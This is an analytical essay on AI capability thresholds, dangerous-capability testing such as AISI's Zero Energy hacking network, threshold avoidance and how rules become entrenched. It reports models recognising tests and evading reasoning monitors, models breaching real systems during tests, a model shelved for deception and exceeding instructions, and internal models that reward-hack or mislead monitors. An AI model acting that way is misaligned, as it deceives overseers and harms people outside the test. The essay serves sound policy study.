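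Testers can write harder tasks, but these take a long time to prepare. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to time how long tasks take people, so Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Fifty such tasks, with two programmers on each, would cost at least $800,000, which is small next to the cost of training a leading model. Recruiting the programmers is harder than paying them, because each would have to give up about a month, and Lee doubts that many experienced ones would. Long tasks in real workplaces also differ from test tasks, because goals change along the way and people may disagree about whether the work was done well.

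### From no successes to every one

AISI's newest simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) when building it, and security experts reviewed the design. In earlier simulations, AISI planted a weak route for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI planted none this time because it wanted to know whether a model could find a way in by itself.

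AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median cost of a success was about $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

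Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results do not describe the public versions. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, much as if an attacker had already got into the network, although the models had no login details. The lack of internet access, which a real attacker would have, made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search.

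None of this explains the difference between the models. The setup error seems to have helped all three alike, and Sol still failed. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, but a rule that cleared Sol on this test and assumed the next model would be only slightly better would have been badly wrong.

The change was less abrupt on tests with graded difficulty, where Sol already had some success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the "elite" group. On a separate test of whole attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Moderate gains on each stage of a long attack multiply, as in the ten-step weapon example, and can turn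 near-certain failure into near-certain success.

Partial credit for completed steps gives some warning before a model can finish a whole simulation. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview later averaged 22. Steps are harder to count on Zero Energy, because a network without a planted route has no fixed list of them. As simulations become more realistic, partial progress may become harder to measure.

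Forecasts have underestimated how quickly models' hacking ability is improving. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded that rate too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and expected it to last "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but models solved it the first time AISI used it.

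Developers can't avoid such surprises just by not training models to hack. AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Still, testing did find this danger before the public could use the model. In August, OpenAI said, based on its own early tests, that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI examined a pre-launch version, and OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk help with hacking. This is about the best recent case for capability tests, but it depended on OpenAI acting on preliminary results, since AISI published its findings two weeks after OpenAI's own document on the model.

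### Models that recognise a test

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported increased signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, or behave better than usual and so look more trustworthy than it is. Recognising a test does not show that a model does either, and GPT-6.2 Astra evidently did not hide its hacking ability from AISI, since it succeeded every time. But as models get better at telling tests from real use, a failed attempt becomes weaker evidence that they can't do something. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects a refusal or deliberate underperformance before treating it as a limit on ability.

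Testers could respond by making tests more like the real world, but that can be dangerous. CyberScoop reported that during a test in July 2026, a configuration error let OpenAI's models reach the public internet, where they broke into a real site that they took to be part of the test. Models can mistake the real world for a test, and that mistake can hurt people outside the test.

AISI had a worse incident, in which AI agents it was testing took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its highest-risk hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It could not resume most of its testing until around the end of September. The restrictions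 are sensible, but they widen the gap between what an agent can do in a test and what it could do for an attacker.

### What it costs to allow for error

Testers can set a warning threshold well below the capability level they consider dangerous. How far below depends on how fast models improve between tests, which is hard to know, as AISI's changing estimates show. Under its November estimate, the length of task a model can do doubles every eight months, so it grows by a factor of 1.4 in four months. Under its February estimate, the length doubles every 4.7 months and grows by a factor of 1.8 in four months. A developer that tested every four months and left a margin of 1.5 would have had enough margin under the November estimate but not under the February one.

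A wider margin restricts more harmless models. It also requires a test with graded scores, because Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy did not show how close it was to succeeding. The Frontier Model Forum describes an alternative in which a score near a threshold leads to deeper testing instead of immediate restrictions. This restricts fewer harmless models, but staff have to run slow, expensive studies while the model is on hold.

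Developers can also treat "cannot rule out" as a positive result, as OpenAI did with Astra. In the invented example, suppose this stricter reading cuts the share of dangerous models the test misses from 30% to 10%, but raises the share of harmless models it flags from 10% to 40%. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous then falls from 7.7% to 4%, but developers have to restrict 320 harmless models instead of 80.

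That burden falls mostly on ordinary users and small security teams. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to a smaller group of approved security users, whom it still monitors. Defenders outside that group get more refusals. This reply also gets weaker with time. As tests run out, developers will be unable to rule out danger in more and more models. Eventually the result will be positive for every leading model and will no longer distinguish between them. The quality of the safeguards is then what matters, and capability tests do not measure it.

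Testing during training can find dangerous capabilities in models that a company uses internally before release or never releases. Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, so testing ten successive versions of a model this way would cost about $20,000. Developers can also watch pretraining loss on scientific text for early signs of a particular skill. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that a benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet had its later training, and studies with human volunteers take too long to repeat for every version. Each test of a dangerous skill also risks another accident like AISI's.

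Monitoring after release can reveal abilities that testers missed, because millions of users try things that no tester would. But it detects some of those abilities only after they have caused harm. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the warnings earlier in the year. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, later reported that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

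These attackers exploited only known weaknesses, using widely available hacking software and either cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. So the first clear rise in harm did not require the abilities that Zero Energy tests for, and a threshold for new attacks on well-defended targets would not have caught the models involved. Monitoring detected that well-known, previously slow attacks had become cheaper and faster, which a capability test would have missed.

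Developers can monitor only the models on their own servers, and only by reading what customers do. For downloadable models, tests of the leading closed systems mainly give advance warning. Open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading systems on The Last Ones when The Decoder reported on them. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, they were 6 to 10 months behind. AISI cautioned that its later results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. If a seven-month lag held for Zero Energy, by about mid-2027 anyone could download a model able to break into such a network.

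## How developers respond to thresholds and tests

Developers know where the thresholds are and what the tests look for, and they can change their behaviour accordingly. People's tendency to change what they do because somebody is measuring them is called reactivity. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examined it in American law schools, which a magazine ranked every year. The magazine counted students' entrance scores, so schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high scores. Some also enrolled weaker applicants as part-time students, whose scores the magazine left out.

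Goodhart's law is closely related. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Training compute tracked capability fairly well while developers bought as much of it as they thought useful. A developer that takes on legal duties above 10^26 FLOP has a new reason to improve capability by other means, and the more it succeeds, the less a regulator can infer about capability from a FLOP total.

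A developer can respond to a rule as its writers hoped, such as by testing a model or guarding its weights better. It can also move the activity outside the rule's scope, for instance by keeping a model in-house when the duties begin at release. A third option is to change how it counts what the rule measures or, if the threshold is in its own policy, to rewrite the threshold.

### French firms with 49 employees

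Economists have measured responses to thresholds well in France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. At that size it must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but French firms clustered just below 50 employees, and there were less than half as many firms at 50 as at 49.

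Firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some had chosen not to grow. The three economists estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found that the cluster of French firms just below employee thresholds was much smaller in payroll records than in the firms' tax returns. Some firms had apparently avoided hiring, while others had hired and underreported their headcount. A regulator with only the tax returns could not have told the two apart.

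### The same test for training runs

The method would work for AI models too. A researcher would sort training runs into narrow bands by compute, fit a smooth trend to the counts in bands well away from the threshold, and compare that trend with the counts near the threshold. The counts in this table are invented.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Runs the trend predicts | Runs counted |
|---|---|---|
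| 2.5 to 4.0 × 10^25 | 24 | 25 |
| 4.0 to 6.3 × 10^25 | 21 | 20 |
| 6.3 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 18 | 28 |
| 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 15 | 5 |
| 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^26 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 to 4.0 × 10^26 | 9 | 9 |

The trend predicts 15 runs just above the threshold, but only five appear there, and ten more than expected appear just below it. About two thirds of the developers who would have landed just above the threshold therefore seem to have stayed under it. Chance alone would produce a count of five or fewer only about three times in 1,000.

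There are too few training runs today to test properly whether developers are avoiding the rule. In April 2025, only two known public models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the trend predicted 1.5 runs in the band above the threshold instead of 15, a researcher would find none there 22% of the time even if no developer was avoiding the rule.

Companies also rarely disclose how much compute they used to train a model, and outside estimates are too rough to place models in narrow bands. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, from 1 to 5 × 10^26 operations, covers three and a half of the bands in the table. Even if models did cluster at similar totals, the reason might be that their developers have similar budgets. To attribute a cluster to the threshold, a researcher would want to see it appear after a law took effect, and only among companies the law covers.

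The little that companies have disclosed does not suggest that they are avoiding thresholds. Anthropic said that many of its 2026 models used much less than 10^26 FLOP, and a company trying to avoid a threshold has no reason to stop far below it. Large developers also have little to gain from staying below the threshold in California's law. A company that has passed it once keeps its company-wide duties, so making its next model smaller would only spare it a release report.

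### What OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

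This is good evidence that a company will hold back a finished model after bad test results, but weaker evidence that capability thresholds work, because the Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, which don't include deception. OpenAI seems to have applied a separate standard for alignment, how reliably a model does what people intend. It also had a commercial reason to wait, since few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides it.

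The threshold itself had more influence on how OpenAI handled the original Astra. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking ability. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and did not redefine Critical to avoid the label. But Washington had restricted comparable models since June, so OpenAI would have had reason to be cautious even without its own framework.

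Safeguards cost enough to give developers a motive to avoid them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra compute for OpenAI's new controls at about 20% during development. That would be $200 million on a hypothetical $1 billion development compute budget. Accidents also help explain this spending, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that models under test got into real organisations' systems.

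OpenAI has also moved some of its requirements earlier. On the day it confirmed the shelving, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Outsiders cannot tell by how much, because they do not know when each model would otherwise have come out.

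### One policy, version by version

A company that writes its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest framework to track changes in, because Anthropic keeps a dated list of revisions with a short description of each.

| Version | What changed | Anthropic's situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First thresholds, with a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind | The higher thresholds were still several model generations away |
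| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three; fixed safety margin dropped | It had finished its latest tests three days late, and those in one area were not designed to show the margin |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes; the one for AI research split in two | Its models were still on the ASL-2 protections |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against theft no longer had to cover any sophisticated insiders | The ASL-3 protections took effect later that month |
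| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause removed | Two weeks earlier, it had said the threshold for AI research was getting hard to rule out |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust that helps oversee the company may request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Risk reports had become part of the policy in version 3.0 |

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's 2023 policy, which said that its safety levels implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 removed that promise and added public safety goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. An appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", covers commitments that depend on other companies.

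One reason Anthropic gave in its announcement of version 3.0 was that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial finished. The strictest protections were also probably beyond any one company. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

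Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for its policy change. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

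Anthropic's policy changes are consistent with both learning and avoidance. A company that was only learning would tighten its policy about as often as it loosened it. Anthropic did tighten its policy by adding thresholds in 2025 and giving the trust more power in 2026. But the provisions it loosened were mostly ones it had just missed or would soon have to meet. The promise to pause did not constrain Anthropic while the higher thresholds were far off, and Anthropic removed it, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels".

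The company does deserve some credit for dropping the promise publicly, which let outsiders criticise the decision. It said it could instead have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, which would have kept the promise in name only.

The policy also made Anthropic do things that competition would have discouraged. To meet its own standard on weapons, the company built classifiers and turned them on even though it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. These filters use compute and sometimes refuse legitimate customers. Anthropic is the only source for why it built them, but the policy is the most likely cause, since the company had financial and competitive reasons not to build them.

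Anthropic's promise to pause seems to have mattered less than either side of the argument assumed. Nine months after dropping the promise, the company paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. It had also delayed the pretraining of one model to allow more security work.

### Models that stay inside

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think training should stop.

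A rule that begins at release would encourage companies to keep strong models in-house, but the rules do not seem to be the main cause. Mills's sources talk about control, describing models that cheat to earn rewards in training and models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Companies also have a commercial reason, since a model that speeds up research is worth more to its developer if rivals cannot use it.

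Existing law gives developers little room to avoid regulation by keeping models internal. California requires large developers to report on the catastrophic risks of internal use, and the European Commission counts some internally used models as already on the market. A release-based licence like the one in the MONITOR Act would give companies a legal reason to keep models internal, in addition to the reasons they already have.

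Not releasing a model doesn't remove the danger, whatever the developer's motive. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models. One was a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Some people in the industry would let outsiders use the strongest models only through products for fields such as science and mathematics, without direct access to the models. Regulators would then have to decide whether selling such products counts as releasing the model. If it does not, a company could earn money from a model for years without needing a release licence.

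### The first year of California's law

The clearest effect of SB 53 so far is on developers' documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework exist to comply with SB 53 and similar laws.

It is less clear whether the law has made any developer more careful. OpenAI says its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the one California enforces and, unlike that one, does not depend on compute thresholds. The company says this separation lets it go further than the law requires. The separation may also let it weaken its own framework without changing the legal one, although California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply.

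There is little public evidence on compliance. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues advised California on how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, but gave little evidence of how well companies were complying. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised totals of critical safety incidents every year from January 2027. Those totals will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that few incidents occurred or that companies failed to report them.

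### Where the compute could go

Predictions of how developers will respond to compute thresholds are more specific than the evidence so far of how they have responded. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways for a developer to stay under a threshold without giving up capability. The simplest is to train in stages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds another 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the Biden order's threshold of 10^26, but it was unclear whether the order counted the second stage. California and the EU now count it, which largely closes this loophole in their laws.

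Reusing an old model is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to train a new model by up to about tenfold if they use an existing one, and they want officials to adjust for this. A new model trained this way with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might then count as 2 × 10^26. But officials would have to guess the real saving in each case, and the developer would have better information.

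A developer can also train a model less and let it compute more when it answers, as Ansari described. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that cutting training compute a hundredfold this way requires 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute. For a popular product, this uses more compute overall. A model with 300 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens, so a hundredfold increase adds about 6 × 10^16 per answer. After about 1.7 billion answers, or 170 million at the thousandfold rate, the extra inference has used more compute than the developer saved by training with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26. A chatbot with 200 million daily users would reach 1.7 billion answers in about a week. A company using the model only for its own research, or a small group planning an attack, might never reach either total.

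From late 2024, developers moved towards reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as someone worried about loopholes would have predicted. The move can be explained without any rule, since Epoch AI's figures show that the later stages of training gave more improvement for the money. DeepSeek also turned to reinforcement learning, although outside estimates put its base model well below both the American and the European thresholds, so it had no threshold to avoid. Its chips were scarce, which gave it a similar reason to economise. A threshold might have nudged the American companies slightly in the same direction, but no public evidence shows that it did.

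### What a limit on loss would change

Nobody has yet adopted Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss, so arguments about how companies would respond are forecasts. Kaplan predicts a shift to heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could make models more dangerous because it carries a greater risk that their behaviour will drift from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which models earn rewards) and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

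This is more worrying than ordinary avoidance because a developer that shifts effort to a riskier stage of training might become more dangerous, unlike a French firm that stays at 49 employees. Kaplan would therefore track a model's ability to evade monitoring, its overall capability after training, and how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI's proposed documentation for reinforcement learning runs would cover part of the same gap if companies adopted it along with a limit on loss.

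A limit could also cause unused training methods to accumulate. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, argue that companies would keep looking for better pretraining methods while the limit stopped them from using what they found. Thieves or leakers could pass the methods on, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. Lorica reports that Kaplan sees the same problem, and that Pachocki expects a burst of discoveries about training methods as early as 2027, possibly with AI's help. If a limit were in force by then, many of those discoveries could go unused and add to the accumulation.

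As a rough example, suppose a limit freezes pretraining for 12 months, and researchers find better methods at half the usual pace because they cannot try them on the largest runs. They would accumulate six months of progress, and the next model after the limit ends would use all of it at once, leaving developers six months behind the old trend. If research had continued at full pace, that model would return them to the old trend. Society would have gained 12 months to prepare, but models would then improve by a year's worth in a single jump, with little time to test the stages in between.

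Larsen and colleagues think stored-up progress makes a limit harmful only if the later burst does more damage than the extra time does good. They also think a limit that is lifted gradually, or never lifted, might produce no burst. Nearly every way of slowing AI stores up some progress. If companies moved chips from research to serving customers, they could move them back. If they had to wait before deploying a model, unused capability would build up, as it already has in the internal models that Mills describes. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a limit that also restrains research on pretraining methods.

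### Measures a company could distort by accident

Dean and Larsen designed the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) with Goodhart's law in mind. Each company would log all its computing and regularly publish how much went to each use, such as making models more capable or serving customers. In their example, an unrestrained company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, and a company that has slowed down uses 20%.

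Dean and Larsen warn that a company could distort its figures for safety and capability research without lying. Much research improves both, and staff who want to stay under a limit may honestly count doubtful cases as safety research. Work on rented computers might also go uncounted. They think their basic method could not verify a slowdown under this pressure, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

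One proposed check is to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of the compute in that category belonged in capabilities research, the sample would include at least one misfiled project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. An auditor would still have to recognise from the description that a project was misfiled, and the company's own staff would know most about its purpose.

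## How these rules become hard to change

When developers adapt to a rule, officials have to update it to keep it useful. A company can change its own threshold as soon as its leaders agree, but a threshold in a statute stays until somebody with legal power changes it. By then, other laws, compliance programmes and jobs may depend on it. Entrenchment happens when a rule becomes hard to change even after the reasons for it have weakened.

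### Two explanations

The political scientist Paul Pierson took one explanation from economics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). A process has increasing returns when each step in one direction makes another step that way more attractive. He illustrates this with an urn holding one red ball and one black one. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red ball it is 3/4. The proportion of red balls settles after many draws, but every final proportion is equally likely at the start, so the first few random draws largely determine the result.

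Pierson, following the economist Brian Arthur, named four conditions that produce this pattern: an arrangement costs a lot to set up, people get better at using it, it becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people plan on the assumption that it will last. The first condition hardly applies to a compute threshold, because counting operations is cheap. The third applies strongly, because a developer that sells in several states saves money if those states all define a frontier model the same way. Pierson thought politics was more prone to increasing returns than markets are, because politicians rarely look far past the next election, it is hard to tell whether a policy is failing, and constitutions are designed to make laws difficult to change.

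In *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation* (2014), Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons trace emissions trading from American experiments in the 1970s to its spread around the world. Economists, officials, consultants and traders gathered around the idea, forming what Voß and Simons call an instrument constituency. Members of such a group expect the instrument to serve a public purpose, but also to bring them work, income or standing. They don't have to agree about the purpose, and they may look for new problems that their instrument could solve.

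The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI rules. If Pierson's coordination effect explains why a threshold lasts, the number should be hard to change, because the benefit comes from everyone using the same one. A constituency defends having a threshold but may welcome a different number. AI auditors, for instance, would gain clients from a lower threshold.

A constituency for auditing is already forming. California recently adopted a framework for organisations that verify AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Experts also move between the bodies involved. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to carrying out SB 53, one is now at the California office that receives incident reports, one is at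 Anthropic and an adviser, Dean Ball, is at OpenAI. This is weak evidence of self-interest, because few people know the subject. Ball had argued for replacing model thresholds with rules on companies, so the group doesn't agree about compute.

### One number, copied

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Secretary to decide which models should face reporting duties, and set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to apply until then. The department had not finished that work when President Trump revoked the order.

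| Date | Text | Use of 10^26 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Reporting to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Safety duties, if training also cost over $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion rule | Export licences for the weights of unpublished models | Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule |
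| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Definition of a frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Definition of a frontier model | Amended in March 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
| 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Definition of a frontier model | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| July 2026 | Federal FRONTIER Act | Decides which models the bill covers | Not passed |

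Four of these seven texts came after the order was revoked. One of them, SB 53, even kept the order's wording, covering models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". California's legislators kept this number but changed other parts of the definition. They dropped the order's lower threshold for biological models and counted the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total.

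The figure was originally justified as being above every known model. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, dates the first model above the threshold to February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. The justification therefore no longer held when California passed SB 53 seven months later, using the same figure to identify models already at the frontier.

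The clearest sign of a coordination effect comes from New York. When the state adopted California's language in March 2026, it dropped its own coverage of smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, which had been a sensible answer to a known weakness of compute thresholds. A House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act uses the same definition as California.

Copying doesn't prove entrenchment, though, because a legislature short of time may borrow a definition that nobody objects to. In 2024 and 2025, few companies had a reason to object to a threshold that hardly any model had crossed. Newsom's behaviour fits this explanation, since he signed a law with the same threshold and much lighter duties a year after vetoing SB 1047. The real test of entrenchment will be whether the threshold gets changed once it starts to do harm and changing it takes effort.

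### Who may change the number

Successive California bills gave officials less power to revise the threshold. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have issued regulations every year to update the definition of a covered model, subject to a board's approval, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. A July 2025 version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking, according to a California Assembly analysis. By September, the Department of Technology could only offer guidance to the Legislature, according to a later Assembly analysis. Legislators must adopt any update themselves, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). When he signed the law, the Governor of California (2025) listed the department's yearly recommendations as a benefit,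 under the heading "Responsiveness".

Nobody has yet used this procedure. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and in August 2026 their entry in the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed. The review is required every year, with no end date.

The statute also tells the department what to consider, and this list, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, favours keeping a compute threshold. The department should prefer definitions that developers can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A FLOP total does well on the first two criteria, while a definition based on dangerous capabilities does badly on both. The department must also align with any federal definition that is consistent with the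 law's purposes. If Congress copied California's figure, the state would then have a legal reason to keep it.

The procedure is also slow. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about 17-fold in 19 months (6^(19/12)). If it falls threefold a year, it falls about sixfold in that time. An urgency bill can take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds vote.

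The European Commission has much more power. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission had not used the power by July 2026, despite the calls for a new threshold.

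The European Commission has an understandable reason to delay changing the threshold. Raising it would look like a concession to industry, and lowering it would cover more small European firms and give the AI Office more work. A developer just above the threshold can also argue that its own model lacks the relevant capabilities, so the companies with the strongest complaints can seek an exemption without asking the Commission to change the threshold.

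Neither the Californian nor the European threshold has an expiry date. The Commission's power to amend the European threshold lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

### The dispute over 10^25

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Washington. It classed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, quickly objected. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he granted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

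Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei appealed for federal legislation. He argued that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP that leading models take, and that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sam McCandlish cited Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models to defend the 10^25 threshold, since a threshold of 10^26 would miss some frontier models.

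Both men can be right about their numbers, because the largest models may take 10^27 FLOP while others at the frontier take less than a tenth of that. McCandlish has the better argument about which models are dangerous today, but Sacks has a fair point that a fixed threshold will cover cheaper training runs over time. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and if a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, the same run would cost under $2 million by 2028. This supports adding a test of company size, as the state laws do for their heaviest duties, but does little to support a higher compute threshold.

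The dispute over the number drew attention away from the rest of the draft, which was weaker. Hashim, writing in Transformer, pointed out that outside evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. The court would not defer to the department and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do. The draft would override the three state laws on frontier AI. It would also not let the department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress.

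His main criticism is that a weak law could use up the political opportunity for a strong one, because legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem, companies would resist paying twice to adapt, and the states, which might have tried something tougher, would have lost the power to do so. Transformer conceded that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

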